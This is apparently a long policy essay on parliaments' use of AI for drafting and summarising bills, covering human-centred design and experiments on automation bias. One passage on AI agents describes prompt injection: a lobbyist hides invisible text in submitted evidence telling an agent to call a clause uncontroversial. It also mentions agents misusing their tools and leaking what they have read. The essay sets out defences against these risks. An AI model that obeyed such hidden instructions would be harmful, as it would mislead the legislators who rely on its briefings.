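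The office was busy long before this. Its head, Warren Burke, told a House appropriations subcommittee in March 2026 that it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced barely a third of those bills. The number of amendments was 46% higher than in the 114th Congress eight years earlier. In 2025 the office had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff. If those attorneys had the same workload as in the 118th Congress, each would prepare about 390 bills and 275 amendments in two years.

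These figures show how little slack the office has. They do not show that AI has increased the workload, because they mostly describe the period before AI drafting became common in the House. Burke was also speaking to the subcommittee that decides his budget. A year earlier, in Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, he had asked it for $18.4 million. He therefore had no reason to play down the pressure on his staff, though the counts of bills and attorneys are hard to exaggerate.

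The number of attorneys has grown by 59% since the 116th Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% have served less than ten years. Rapid hiring usually lowers average experience, so veterans are not necessarily leaving. The drop still matters for reviewing AI drafts, because someone who has seen a statute amended several times can more easily spot a wrong cross-reference in fluent legal language. The officials in Rome also worried that AI is taking over the routine tasks through which junior parliamentary staff used to learn procedure. If so, parliaments will need more people who can catch a model's mistakes, but new staff will have fewer chances to learn how.

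TaxProf Blog's *AI slop floods legislative counsel after decades of declining congressional capacity* (2026) places the House's trouble in a longer history in which partisan interests have gradually displaced experts in writing tax law. On this view, generative AI may be the end point of a long loss of skill. When an office uses AI to turn an idea directly into statutory text, it skips most of the dialogue in which experts used to test the policy against the wording. And if expert staff spend their time looking for invented references, they have less time to advise on the substance of bills.

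This dialogue is easy to undervalue because it looks like a delay. An attorney asked to draft the tenants' right of appeal would probably call the member's office to ask whether it should cover tenants who have stopped paying rent. The member would then have to decide, perhaps after asking her colleagues. A language model can also ask questions before it drafts, and an office could instruct it to, but an aide who wants an amendment by the evening may tell the model to choose the answers itself.

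### How often does AI get it wrong?

The stories from Brussels and Washington do not show how often AI drafting goes wrong. Calculating an error rate would require checking all the texts that members and staff produced with AI, including the good ones, against a standard. Lawyers who repair drafts mainly see the ones that need repair, and they may never learn that a clean draft came from a model. The stories could therefore make AI drafting look worse than it is.

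The known cases could also make legislatures' use of AI look better than it is. Invented statutes and phrases such as "Claude responded" are visible on the page, so people find them and reporters write about them. When a summary leaves out a clause, the people who rely on it do not know, so the error goes unreported. In Skitka's terms, nearly all the known cases are commission errors, but omission errors may be just as common.

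The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides Congress with non-partisan research, has come closest to measuring performance. FedScoop reports that it tested six language models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and Legis1 puts the number of summaries they produced at 3,000. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Representative Julie Johnson warned other policymakers against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

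The 97% of summaries that failed did not necessarily contain false statements. Some may have failed for other reasons, such as being badly organised or giving too much space to a minor provision. CRS writes for both parties and has strict standards, so a legislative assistant might have found many of the rejected summaries useful. It would help to know how many first drafts by human analysts meet the same standards. Language models improved a great deal over those two years, and a single figure for all six probably understates what the best current model can do. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, presented the result while asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists to work on them.

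Even with these reservations, the result is a problem for offices that forward summaries without reading them. It "stunned" members at the hearing, according to FedScoop, although they were already familiar with the technology. Representative Greg Murphy said he had asked an AI whether it should replace CRS and got the answer "probably not". Representative Morgan Griffith was more concerned that chatbots might give partisan answers, which a member who shares the chatbot's slant would find hard to notice.

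CRS has since divided the work of summarising a bill into separate steps to see where AI could help. The Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from full committee hearing on the Congressional Research Service* quotes Donfried on the first candidate, a tool that identifies bills going to the House floor so that analysts can summarise those first. The analysts would still write the summaries and could check the tool's list against the floor schedule.

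## What does human-centred design require of a tool for a legislature?

Human-centred design begins with the work and the people who do it. The Congressional Research Service took a similar approach when it split the work of summarising a bill into steps before looking for places to use AI. ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes four activities that designers repeat until the system meets its users' needs.

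Designers begin by studying the context of use: the users, their tasks, their equipment and the conditions they work in. In the housing example, they would find that the assistant works the evening before the vote and that the member reads the result on her way to the committee. They then write requirements, such as "The member can name the disputed clauses before she votes." "The summary is clear" would not be a useful requirement, because people will disagree about whether a summary meets it.

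Next the designers produce a design, often a rough prototype, and evaluate it with users attempting real tasks. If members in a trial fail to notice clause 14, they return to whichever activity went wrong. The layout may have buried the clause, or the requirements may have mentioned only length. Perhaps nobody learned during the early visits that a fight over one clause can decide a vote.

ISO prescribes this process but lets the design team choose the methods and pass marks. A parliament can therefore complete all four activities and still get a bad tool if it tests with the wrong people or for the wrong goal.

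### High automation and high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put automation and human control on separate axes, so a tool can be high on both. A modern camera sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the picture. Engineers had long assumed that more automation had to mean less human control, and Shneiderman argued that a ten-level scale published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 had misled designers. At the lowest level of that scale the computer offers no help, at the fifth it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at the tenth it decides everything and ignores the human.

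Shneiderman did not want both automation and human control in every case. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide to open it, and people who learn the piano want to play it themselves. He also warned against too much of either. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in switching it off. Too much human control can also be deadly, so some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates these dangers as over-automation and over-control.

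Over-control also occurs in legislatures. An attorney who renumbers cross-references by hand has complete control over a job that software does better. Automating that job would give her more time to ask the member what the amendment is for.

The framework is most convincing for devices whose users can see the result. A photographer can look at a picture and take another if it is bad, but a member who reads a summary cannot see what it leaves out. She would have more control if the tool also listed the clauses that the summary skips. Shneiderman thought that people using systems for legal advice might have time to reflect and consult colleagues, but members often lack that time on the night before a vote. He argued mainly from examples, which show that high automation and high control can go together, but a parliament has to test whether they do in a particular tool.

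### What the parliamentary guidelines add

Two sets of guidelines from 2024 adapt these general ideas to parliaments. *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, edited by Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024), collects the work of 22 experts from 16 countries for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British body that supports democracy abroad. Its 40 guidelines cover ethics, artificial general intelligence, privacy, governance, system design and training. One principle is that AI must preserve the decision-maker's autonomy "without manipulation", a condition missing from ISO's definition of usability. A summary that gently steered every reader towards a yes vote could be quick, pleasant and effective for its users' stated goals but would still break the WFD principle. The experts also want systems whose workings people can explain to different audiences, including lawyers and citizens.

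Parliamentary staff wrote the other set with the IPU. The IPU's *About the Guidelines* recommends starting with small pilots that have clear benefits and manageable risks. For each system, the IPU advises parliaments to choose the type of human oversight according to the risk, write "clear, measurable criteria" for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and test the full range of what the system does. It also recommends a channel for users to report bad output and more frequent human checks on text from generative AI. Usability tests show whether people can reach their goals with a tool. The IPU's criteria would also cover what the tool must never do, but each parliament has to do the hard work of writing them for itself.

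The law imposes only some of these requirements. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, showed how the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act turned good design practice into legal duties for high-risk systems, including testing and design for human oversight. But Gangi Chiodo (2026), in *The hand on the pen*, argues that the Act leaves a significant gap regarding the legislative process.

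### Who is the human?

Critics can fairly call "human-centred" vague. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 definitions and extracted 78 attributes from them, which it reduced to 26, including empathy and attention to human limits. Another review, *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), cites James Landay's view that such AI must centre on users, communities and society at once. A supplier who calls a product human-centred has therefore told a parliament very little. The complaint has less force against a design process that ends in tests a tool can fail. But those tests depend on whose needs the designers had in mind, and people in and around a legislature need different things.

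Rey distinguishes the staff who review what AI produces from the elected representatives who are accountable for what their parliament decides. A reviewer needs to know whether an amendment cites the right section, while a member needs to know what it would do to tenants and landlords, and why she prefers it to the alternatives. Rey therefore concludes that IT teams can decide on cloud services and the administration on its own records, but members should help to decide on tools for legislative research, drafting and contact with voters. The IPU's guidelines show the imbalance between staff and members, since the people it credits with writing them are parliamentary staff.

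A tool that suits clerks and the government may not suit the opposition. In the Italian Senate, according to the IPU, opposition members often table amendments to advertise alternative policies or challenge the government. Some table large numbers that differ by only a few words, to slow a bill down. Software that groups these amendments will help the clerks who sort them and the government, which wants its bill passed. But it will disadvantage an opposition member whose one serious proposal gets lost in a group of 400, and a developer who tested only with clerks would never hear from her. User research can reveal this conflict, but how much obstruction to allow is a matter for the chamber's rules of procedure.

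Citizens are the people furthest from the tool. A tenant will never log in to it, but the amendment affects him, and he may want to know what the amendment does and who chose its terms. He can find out only if the member knows and the parliament keeps suitable records.

### Specifying an amendment-drafting tool

The IPU's *Drafting of amendments to legislative texts* (2024) contains the Italian Senate's plan for a drafting tool. A staff member enters the original text and the proposed changes. A language model checks the changes against legal standards and writes the amendment. A drafting committee then reviews it, and the system logs the work. The plan lists staff, the committee and the IT team as participants, but no senators. The Senate entered "None" under "alternate flows", where designers usually describe what happens when something goes wrong.

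Suppose a parliament wanted a similar tool that also protected its members' judgement, and tested it on the tenants' right of appeal. The figures in this example, like the housing bill, are invented, and a real parliament would set its own. The tool's designers would start by spending a few deadline evenings in the offices of government, opposition and independent members. They might learn that a member's assistant typically gets the member's wish in one sentence and wants the wording by seven o'clock.

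The easiest requirement to meet is that every reference to a law must link to the provision in the official database, in the version now in force. To test this, attorneys plant fifty bad references in a set of drafts, including invented Acts, repealed sections and wrong paragraph numbers. The tool must flag all fifty, because looking up a reference is mechanical. But a flag should not prevent a member from tabling the text. An amendment can legitimately refer to an Act that another pending bill would create, and the right to table amendments should not depend on software. A clerk could accept a flagged text by hand. A working link shows only that a provision exists, so somebody still has to read the provision to check that the amendment relies on it correctly.

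The member's one-sentence instruction leaves many policy choices open, such as whether tenants can stay in the flat while they appeal. The tool must show each choice as a question and leave the corresponding words in the amendment blank. No answer is preselected, and nobody can file the amendment until the member has answered every question from her own account. Testers can check the filing rule in an afternoon by trying to break it. Checking that the tool finds the choices is harder, since a model may fill a gap with wording that looks standard. Two attorneys could list the open choices in thirty sample instructions, and the tool would have to find nine out of ten of them.

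The tool must also show at least two other ways to reach the same aim, such as a longer notice period or a duty to offer mediation. At least one should come from outside the model, perhaps from an earlier amendment or a foreign statute, because a model's alternatives may share the omissions of its first draft. Staff from all parties then judge whether the options differ in substance, a test that three wordings of the same right of appeal would fail.

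Many AI products carry a general warning that they can make mistakes, but this doesn't help a tired assistant find them. The drafting tool should mark the passages that are uncertain. To test the marks, attorneys could check 200 marked and 200 unmarked passages. If they find 40 errors in the marked passages and 10 in the others, the marks are useful, although readers who check only marked text will miss those 10. If they find 25 in each group, the marks don't show where errors are more likely, and the parliament should remove them.

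For equal access, all parties and independents need the same model with the same usage limits, including on the last evening before a deadline. Testers can also submit a hundred pairs of opposite instructions, one strengthening tenants' rights and the other landlords'. Attorneys then score the drafts for legal soundness, and neither side should score consistently higher. The tool's log helps to trace errors, but it needs protection because it could show the majority what the opposition is preparing. Testers should try to open an opposition office's log from a government account to confirm that access is blocked.

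In a final trial, some members would draft an amendment with the tool and others would draft one with an attorney. The next day, a colleague would question each member for ten minutes about who gains, who loses and which alternative the member rejected. If those who used the tool gave clearly worse answers, the designers would have to revise it, even if every link worked. Members have little time, so the trial would be small and would detect only large differences. Links, marks and blanks are plausible ways to keep people attentive, but only experiments can show which of them reduce uncritical acceptance.

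### How much review is enough?

Even a well-designed tool will produce more text than people can check carefully. Mark Egge, a self-described "AI evangelist", told a summit of American state legislatures in Chicago in July 2026 that it no longer makes sense to require a human in the loop for everything. He wanted the amount of review to depend on the stakes of each decision. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, takes this to mean that fewer decisions will need human review each year as systems build up a good record. This stronger claim is her reading of his view, and she had written to Egge to ask exactly what he meant.

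The best argument for scaling review to the stakes is that reviewers have limited attention. An attorney who must approve every corrected comma and every new criminal offence will probably approve both at the same speed. If she can skip the commas, she has time for the offence. The IPU also accepts that having a person mediate every decision is not always desirable or feasible. A strict rule that everybody breaks is worse than a modest one that people follow, because outsiders will think somebody has checked the work when nobody has.

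But someone has to judge the stakes before the review. Clause 14 probably looked like a minor provision on payment records to anyone who had not followed the dispute. If the model decides which clauses are important, its own omissions can go undetected. It is also hard to establish that a tool has a good record when its worst errors go unnoticed, and success with transcripts is weak evidence that it will summarise well.

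The POPVOX Foundation, which publishes Rey's newsletter, would permanently reserve some functions for humans, including voting, signing and authenticating the official record. The case for this, like Lazar's question of who may decide, does not depend on how well machines perform. A permanent rule also protects against gradual loss. Without one, members might relax the limits a little each year because the machine's latest results made each change look reasonable, and eventually give up a power they would never have surrendered all at once.

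This approach is weak because it protects only the formal act. The housing committee member cast her own vote and tabled the amendment in her own name, so she would have satisfied the POPVOX rule without weighing clause 14.

The two positions overlap, since POPVOX also lets AI do more or less of the drafting and oversight monitoring depending on the stakes. If Rey reads Egge correctly, they disagree about whether a good record can ever justify handing a decision to AI. POPVOX has the better argument on votes and signatures, because accuracy doesn't give anyone the right to vote or sign. Egge has the better argument on proofreading. Most of the difficulty is with drafts and summaries that contain contested choices. A parliament could add those choices to the reserved list, so that software may write the appeal clause but a member must decide who can appeal. Review of the remaining text could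 then vary with the risk, provided the opposition can demand a full check of any provision it thinks important.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has gone further than either side. Rey reports that its documents must declare how much AI was used, and that nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, however good it is.

### What Mauritius and Italy have built

According to the IPU's *Towards the intelligent parliament* (2026), the National Assembly of Mauritius set up governance first, defining roles, risk management and ways to involve members, staff and the public. It then built an AI portal with the United Nations Development Programme. For each request, software finds relevant passages in the parliament's records, and a language model writes an answer from them. The portal summarises debates, searches legislation, helps to draft parliamentary questions and analyses public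 consultations. A separate system transcribes debates almost live, but the reporters keep full authority over the official record.

This is close to what POPVOX recommends, though Rey notes that neither knew of the other's work. It is less complete than the phrase "governance first" suggests, since the assembly was still developing its formal AI policy in July 2026. People check outputs before publication, which suits transcripts and public summaries. But a member may use a private summary or help with a question without publishing anything, so that check would not cover these uses. The IPU describes the system's features and aims but gives no figures for its errors or for how often reporters correct its drafts.

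Italy's Senate has used an amendment-management system called GEM since 2016. Gangi Chiodo ranks it among the most sophisticated AI tools in any parliament. It groups and orders amendments and makes predictions about them, but it does not write them. He sees constitutional risks even in this narrow role, since a processing error could affect what senators scrutinise, and opponents could flood a chamber with machine-written amendments. He concludes from research on automation bias that nominal human oversight is necessary but not sufficient.

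The Chamber of Deputies asked universities and research bodies for proposals in 2024 and chose three of the 28 it received. One of them, GENAI4LEX-B, finds the laws and rulings relevant to a draft, summarises committee amendments and checks whether the draft is consistent with existing law. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the tool combines a language model with legal rules that a computer can apply step by step. Its data come only from official sources, and the team wrote a short guide to help members understand its results. These features meet part of the specification for a drafting tool. But the prototypes sometimes crashed in testing, and nobody has measured their effect on lawmaking. As of July 2026 the Chamber had not deployed the system.

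Monica Palmirani, who leads the project, asks how ministries and parliamentarians can keep their separate roles if they use the same tool, a problem that good sources do not solve. A ministry might draft a bill with help from the same system that the opposition then uses to look for faults in the bill, and both could miss the same ones. Gangi Chiodo lists this growing similarity of thought across branches of government among his constitutional concerns. A parliament could reduce the risk by checking bills with a different model, if it can find out which one the government used.

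The Chamber has also written rules for the tools that deputies already use. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* describes the draft that a committee began to examine in July. The draft matched the level of oversight to the nature and effects of the content, as Egge would, and kept responsibility with whoever orders the use of AI. Briotti (2026), in *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo*, reports that the committee has now adopted the guidelines. The 56-page guidelines include 18 control questions for before, during and after work with a chatbot, and invite each deputy to write a policy for their own staff.

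Making the person who orders the work responsible is a good rule for an office where an assistant types what the deputy signs. The control questions are less likely to work, because they depend on the memory and patience of someone who is using a chatbot to save time. A deputy can also ignore the invitation to write a policy. A designer would try to build some of the questions into the tool, so that nobody has to remember to check whether a statute exists.

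### When the tool acts by itself

A drafting tool stops after producing text for someone to read, but an AI agent can carry out a series of steps without stopping. It might collect the amendments to the housing bill, compare them, write a briefing and email it to the whole committee. According to the IPU, the officials who met in Rome in May 2026 discussed three risks of such agents: someone can hide instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent can use its tools for purposes nobody intended, and it can leak what it has read. As an example of the first risk, a lobbyist could submit evidence with invisible text telling the agent to describe clause 14 as uncontroversial.

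The meeting proposed three principles in response. A person should have control at critical decision points, the mechanisms that oversee an agent should be independent of it, and the parliament should isolate its operations so that one failure does not cause others. For the housing bill, this could mean that the agent is unable to send email outside the office until a named person releases the message. A separate program would check the agent's briefing against the list of clauses, and the agent would be able to read the bill but not change the official copy.

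The officials distinguished between promising human oversight in a policy and building it into the work. They thought that before a parliament deploys an agent, it should know who will supervise the agent, how, and at which points. They also thought the parliament should redesign the process first, because an agent will probably make existing problems worse, for example by helping an office send out more briefings that nobody has read.

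Their advice on buying agents is harder to reconcile with this. They suggested that contracts should set goals, boundaries and security requirements instead of specifying each action in advance. This makes sense when nobody can fully predict the system's steps, but it makes critical decision points harder to identify. The agent may make its most political choice early on, when it decides which amendments are similar enough to compare. If a parliament adds human review only at the end, before the email goes out, the reviewer will be approving a briefing whose main decision they can no longer see.

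### When users like the tool too much

Usability could itself cause over-reliance, because people who find a tool quick and pleasant may check its output less. A designer who responds to every complaint about delays will also remove the pauses in which users might have noticed a mistake. The Italian Senate's plan measures success partly by user satisfaction and the percentage of amendments "requiring minimal human intervention". The plan would not reveal over-reliance, because that percentage would rise whether drafts improved or reviewers stopped reading them.

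This remains a plausible worry about parliaments, not an established effect. However, if the official tool is unpleasant to use, staff will go back to the chatbots on their phones, which the parliament cannot control. Designers therefore need to keep the tool fast for routine work and slow it down only where a member has a real choice to make. For example, it should format an amendment in one click but give a member as long as they need to decide whether tenants in arrears can appeal.

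A parliament could watch for the problem by measuring both satisfaction and over-reliance. Every few months it could plant errors in practice drafts, with the users' consent, and count how many the users accept. If a new version of the tool is more popular but its users accept more of the planted errors, the parliament should go back to the old version.

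## How often do officials follow wrong advice in experiments?

Researchers study over-reliance by giving people advice that is wrong, or that conflicts with other evidence, and counting how often they follow it. In recent experiments with citizens, civil servants and army cadets, between about 5% and 18% of answers followed such advice from a machine. Averaging these rates would not give a figure for officials in general, because the tasks differed and some had no right answer.

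### Two error rates

Over-reliance is the probability that a person accepts advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is the probability that they reject it when it is right. Experimenters need to measure both, because a person can avoid over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it, without evaluating any of it.

Suppose software advises a housing office on whether applicants qualify for rent support, yes or no. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. An official reviews them all and corrects 60% of the wrong ones, so she fixes 30 and lets 20 through. She also overrides 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, which creates 38 new mistakes:

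errors = (50 × 0.40) + (950 × 0.04) = 20 + 38 = 58

The office would have made only 50 errors without her. Her over-reliance is 40% and her under-reliance only 4%, but the smaller rate causes more errors because it applies to nineteen times as many cases. A manager who only counted her 68 overrides would not see that she was right about just 30 of them.

If the software were worse and 200 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same official's review would cut the errors to 112. When 6.25% of the recommendations are wrong, her review introduces as many errors as it corrects, and below that rate it introduces more. A government that improves its software but not its reviewers may therefore reach a point where review makes decisions less accurate.

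This sum treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they seldom are. If the 30 errors she corrects would have left families homeless, and the 38 she adds each cause a week's delay, the review is worth having. The sum also works only for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. A member who rejects one bad amendment can still replace it with another.

### Is the machine to blame?

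If 30 out of 100 officials follow a wrong score from a computer, some of them might have made the same mistake without any advice. Skitka's team checked for this by including a group without an automated aid. Others might have followed any expert. To test that, an experimenter has to show another 100 officials the same wrong score and tell them that a human expert produced it. If 30 of them follow it too, replacing the software with a consultant would change nothing, but if only 15 do, the first group's 15 extra errors are due to the score coming from a computer.

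Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, criticised earlier experiments on risk scores in criminal justice for not comparing the scores with advice from a human. They also objected that participants in those experiments saw nothing that contradicted the score. Automation bias involves discounting contrary information, so those experiments could hardly detect it. Their own three experiments included both a human adviser and contrary evidence.

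### The school board experiments

Participants acted as board members of a Dutch high school who could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had an accuracy rate of 95%.

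The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the one who scored 4 never had the worst written evaluation from the personnel officer. Participants therefore had to choose between the score and the evaluation. The researchers modelled this conflict on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

Participants in the first two studies were citizens from an online panel. Lay people were suitable because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Participants in the third study were civil servants from ministries, local government, water boards, defence and the police, and 41% of those invited responded. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

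| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three studies found automation bias. The differences in how often citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants were small enough to be due to chance, even when the researchers pooled the two citizen samples. With the pooled sample, they could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller one. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

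In these experiments, most people preferred a description to a number when the two conflicted, whoever had produced the number. This doesn't quite show good judgement, because there was no right teacher to dismiss. Participants knew that the score was supposed to be 95% accurate and had no such figure for the personnel officer, so anyone who took the 95% literally had a good reason to follow the score. The large majority who ignored it may have relied on it too little.

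The civil servants answered a few weeks after the Dutch government fell because of the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller, with 6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants, and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the result to the scandal rather than to a lasting distrust of algorithms. They warn that officials may defer more after working with reliable systems for some time.

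### Stereotypes and professional hunches

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name and 12.3% dismissed El Amrani.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction, and not in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.08). Most of the gap came from participants with human advisers. With consultants, dismissals rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for El Amrani, but with the algorithm they rose only from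 10.6% to 11.6%. The study was too small to establish that these two increases really differ. It gives no sign that an algorithm makes people's prejudice worse or cures it.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern and dismissed El Amrani less often than the teacher with the Dutch name (5.0% versus 8.3%). They may have learned from the scandal. They may also have given the answer they thought looked respectable, since a government-owned research programme had invited them. Both the participants and the political climate had changed since the second study, so these data can't show whether civil servants are normally less prejudiced than other citizens.

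American experiments on risk scores had suggested the opposite. In 2019, Green and Chen asked lay people to read details of arrests and predict whether each defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants relied on the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. In a similar experiment that year, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that the algorithm did not significantly change people's decisions, even when participants were paid for accuracy or learned how accurate the algorithm was. However, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward found in 2022 that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even after reading that the algorithm did no better than lay people.

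A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the defendant's liberty as well as the predicted risk. An experiment that asks participants only for a prediction cannot show whether a risk score leads people to give liberty less weight.

Prior beliefs can come from experience as well as from stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case a mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to go to cut off the suspects' escape. Interviews with other officers had established which place officers would choose from experience. After a cash machine robbery, for example, they would choose the one near the motorway, because these robbers usually flee in fast cars.

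Officers trusted the advice more when it matched this professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for matching advice and between 4.7 and 5.0 for conflicting advice. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. A short explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference. In a later experiment on predictive policing with retired officers and lay people, explanations that combined text and images raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions (*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025)).

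Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. The results point in that direction, though the gap is modest and even advice that contradicted the officers' views scored above the middle of the scale. The officers also may not have done anything wrong. Their experience of how robbers escape is evidence, and it makes sense to give more credit to advice that fits the evidence. A teacher's surname, by contrast, is no evidence of how well she teaches. An experiment can detect selective adherence in both cases, but someone must still judge whether the prior belief deserved any weight. Selten and colleagues could not calculate over-reliance because neither place was the right answer, and without a group advised by humans, they could not tell whether officers would treat a colleague's suggestion the same way.

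### Overseeing a discriminatory system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The participants were not public officials, but in hiring and lending, too, a person has to check a machine's judgement of other people.

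The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models used neither. The professionals chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and were paid according to how an applicant they chose had performed. Those who received generic advice had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

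Participants did not follow the advice much. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more money by always following either model. The warning about discrimination did not seem to matter, since participants followed the fair and generic models equally often.

Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians.

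The Joint Research Centre's policy blog has emphasised different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both accounts are right. Overseers can reject most of a system's advice and still pass on its discrimination, because a consistent preference for men in the advice they accept does not cancel out across thousands of decisions, as random errors partly would.

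Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences. Their statistics give this only limited support, because participants' preferences affected their choices about as strongly without AI as with it. Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that their employers influenced them instead. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Someone who accepts a machine's advice at work may therefore be deferring to their employer, which an online experiment without an employer cannot measure.

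The experiment also shows how hard it can be to define wrong advice. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, at about 91% or 92% compared with 85%. Their advice was therefore right more often by the standard that determined participants' pay, but it was worse under discrimination law. Nobody can calculate over-reliance without first choosing a standard, and choosing one is hardest for contested questions such as clause 14.

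### Are trained users better?

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, a task with right answers. In May 2025, the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

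When AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to know the answer, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so the higher figures are closer to the definition of over-reliance. The higher figures exclude participants who had already chosen the wrong answer and stayed with it, which is reasonable for measuring the AI's influence.

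Kahn and colleagues report almost identical "algorithm aversion" in the two groups, at 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are not good evidence of under-reliance. If about half the advice was right, they would mean that participants declined to switch in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe unless the count includes people whose first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

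The cadets' lower over-reliance is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. Timing or skill could also explain it. The cadets took part three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, which is about what guessing would produce and gave the public good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI, but knowledge and experience of AI had no measurable effect. If training made the difference, it may have done so by teaching cadets to check what they see rather than by teaching them about AI.

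Comparing AI with the human analysts in this experiment helps to show how much it mattered that advice came from a machine. In both groups, participants changed their answers slightly more often after AI advice than after human advice, but the difference was at most one percentage point and could be due to chance. Kahn and Horowitz did find a significant difference in the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults. Any preference for machine advice in this task is therefore probably small, which is consistent with the Dutch results.

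Cadets responded much more to what they read about the adviser's testing. They switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life it often would be, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. The cadets trusted a description that gave them no information about accuracy, and an office might do the same when a supplier says a product has passed extensive tests.

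### Why the results disagree

Studies in aviation and healthcare have repeatedly found automation bias, but the Dutch experiments surprisingly found none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is because pilots and doctors have learned to trust the reliable automation they use every day, while participants in the experiments knew little about government algorithms or had recently heard very bad things about one.

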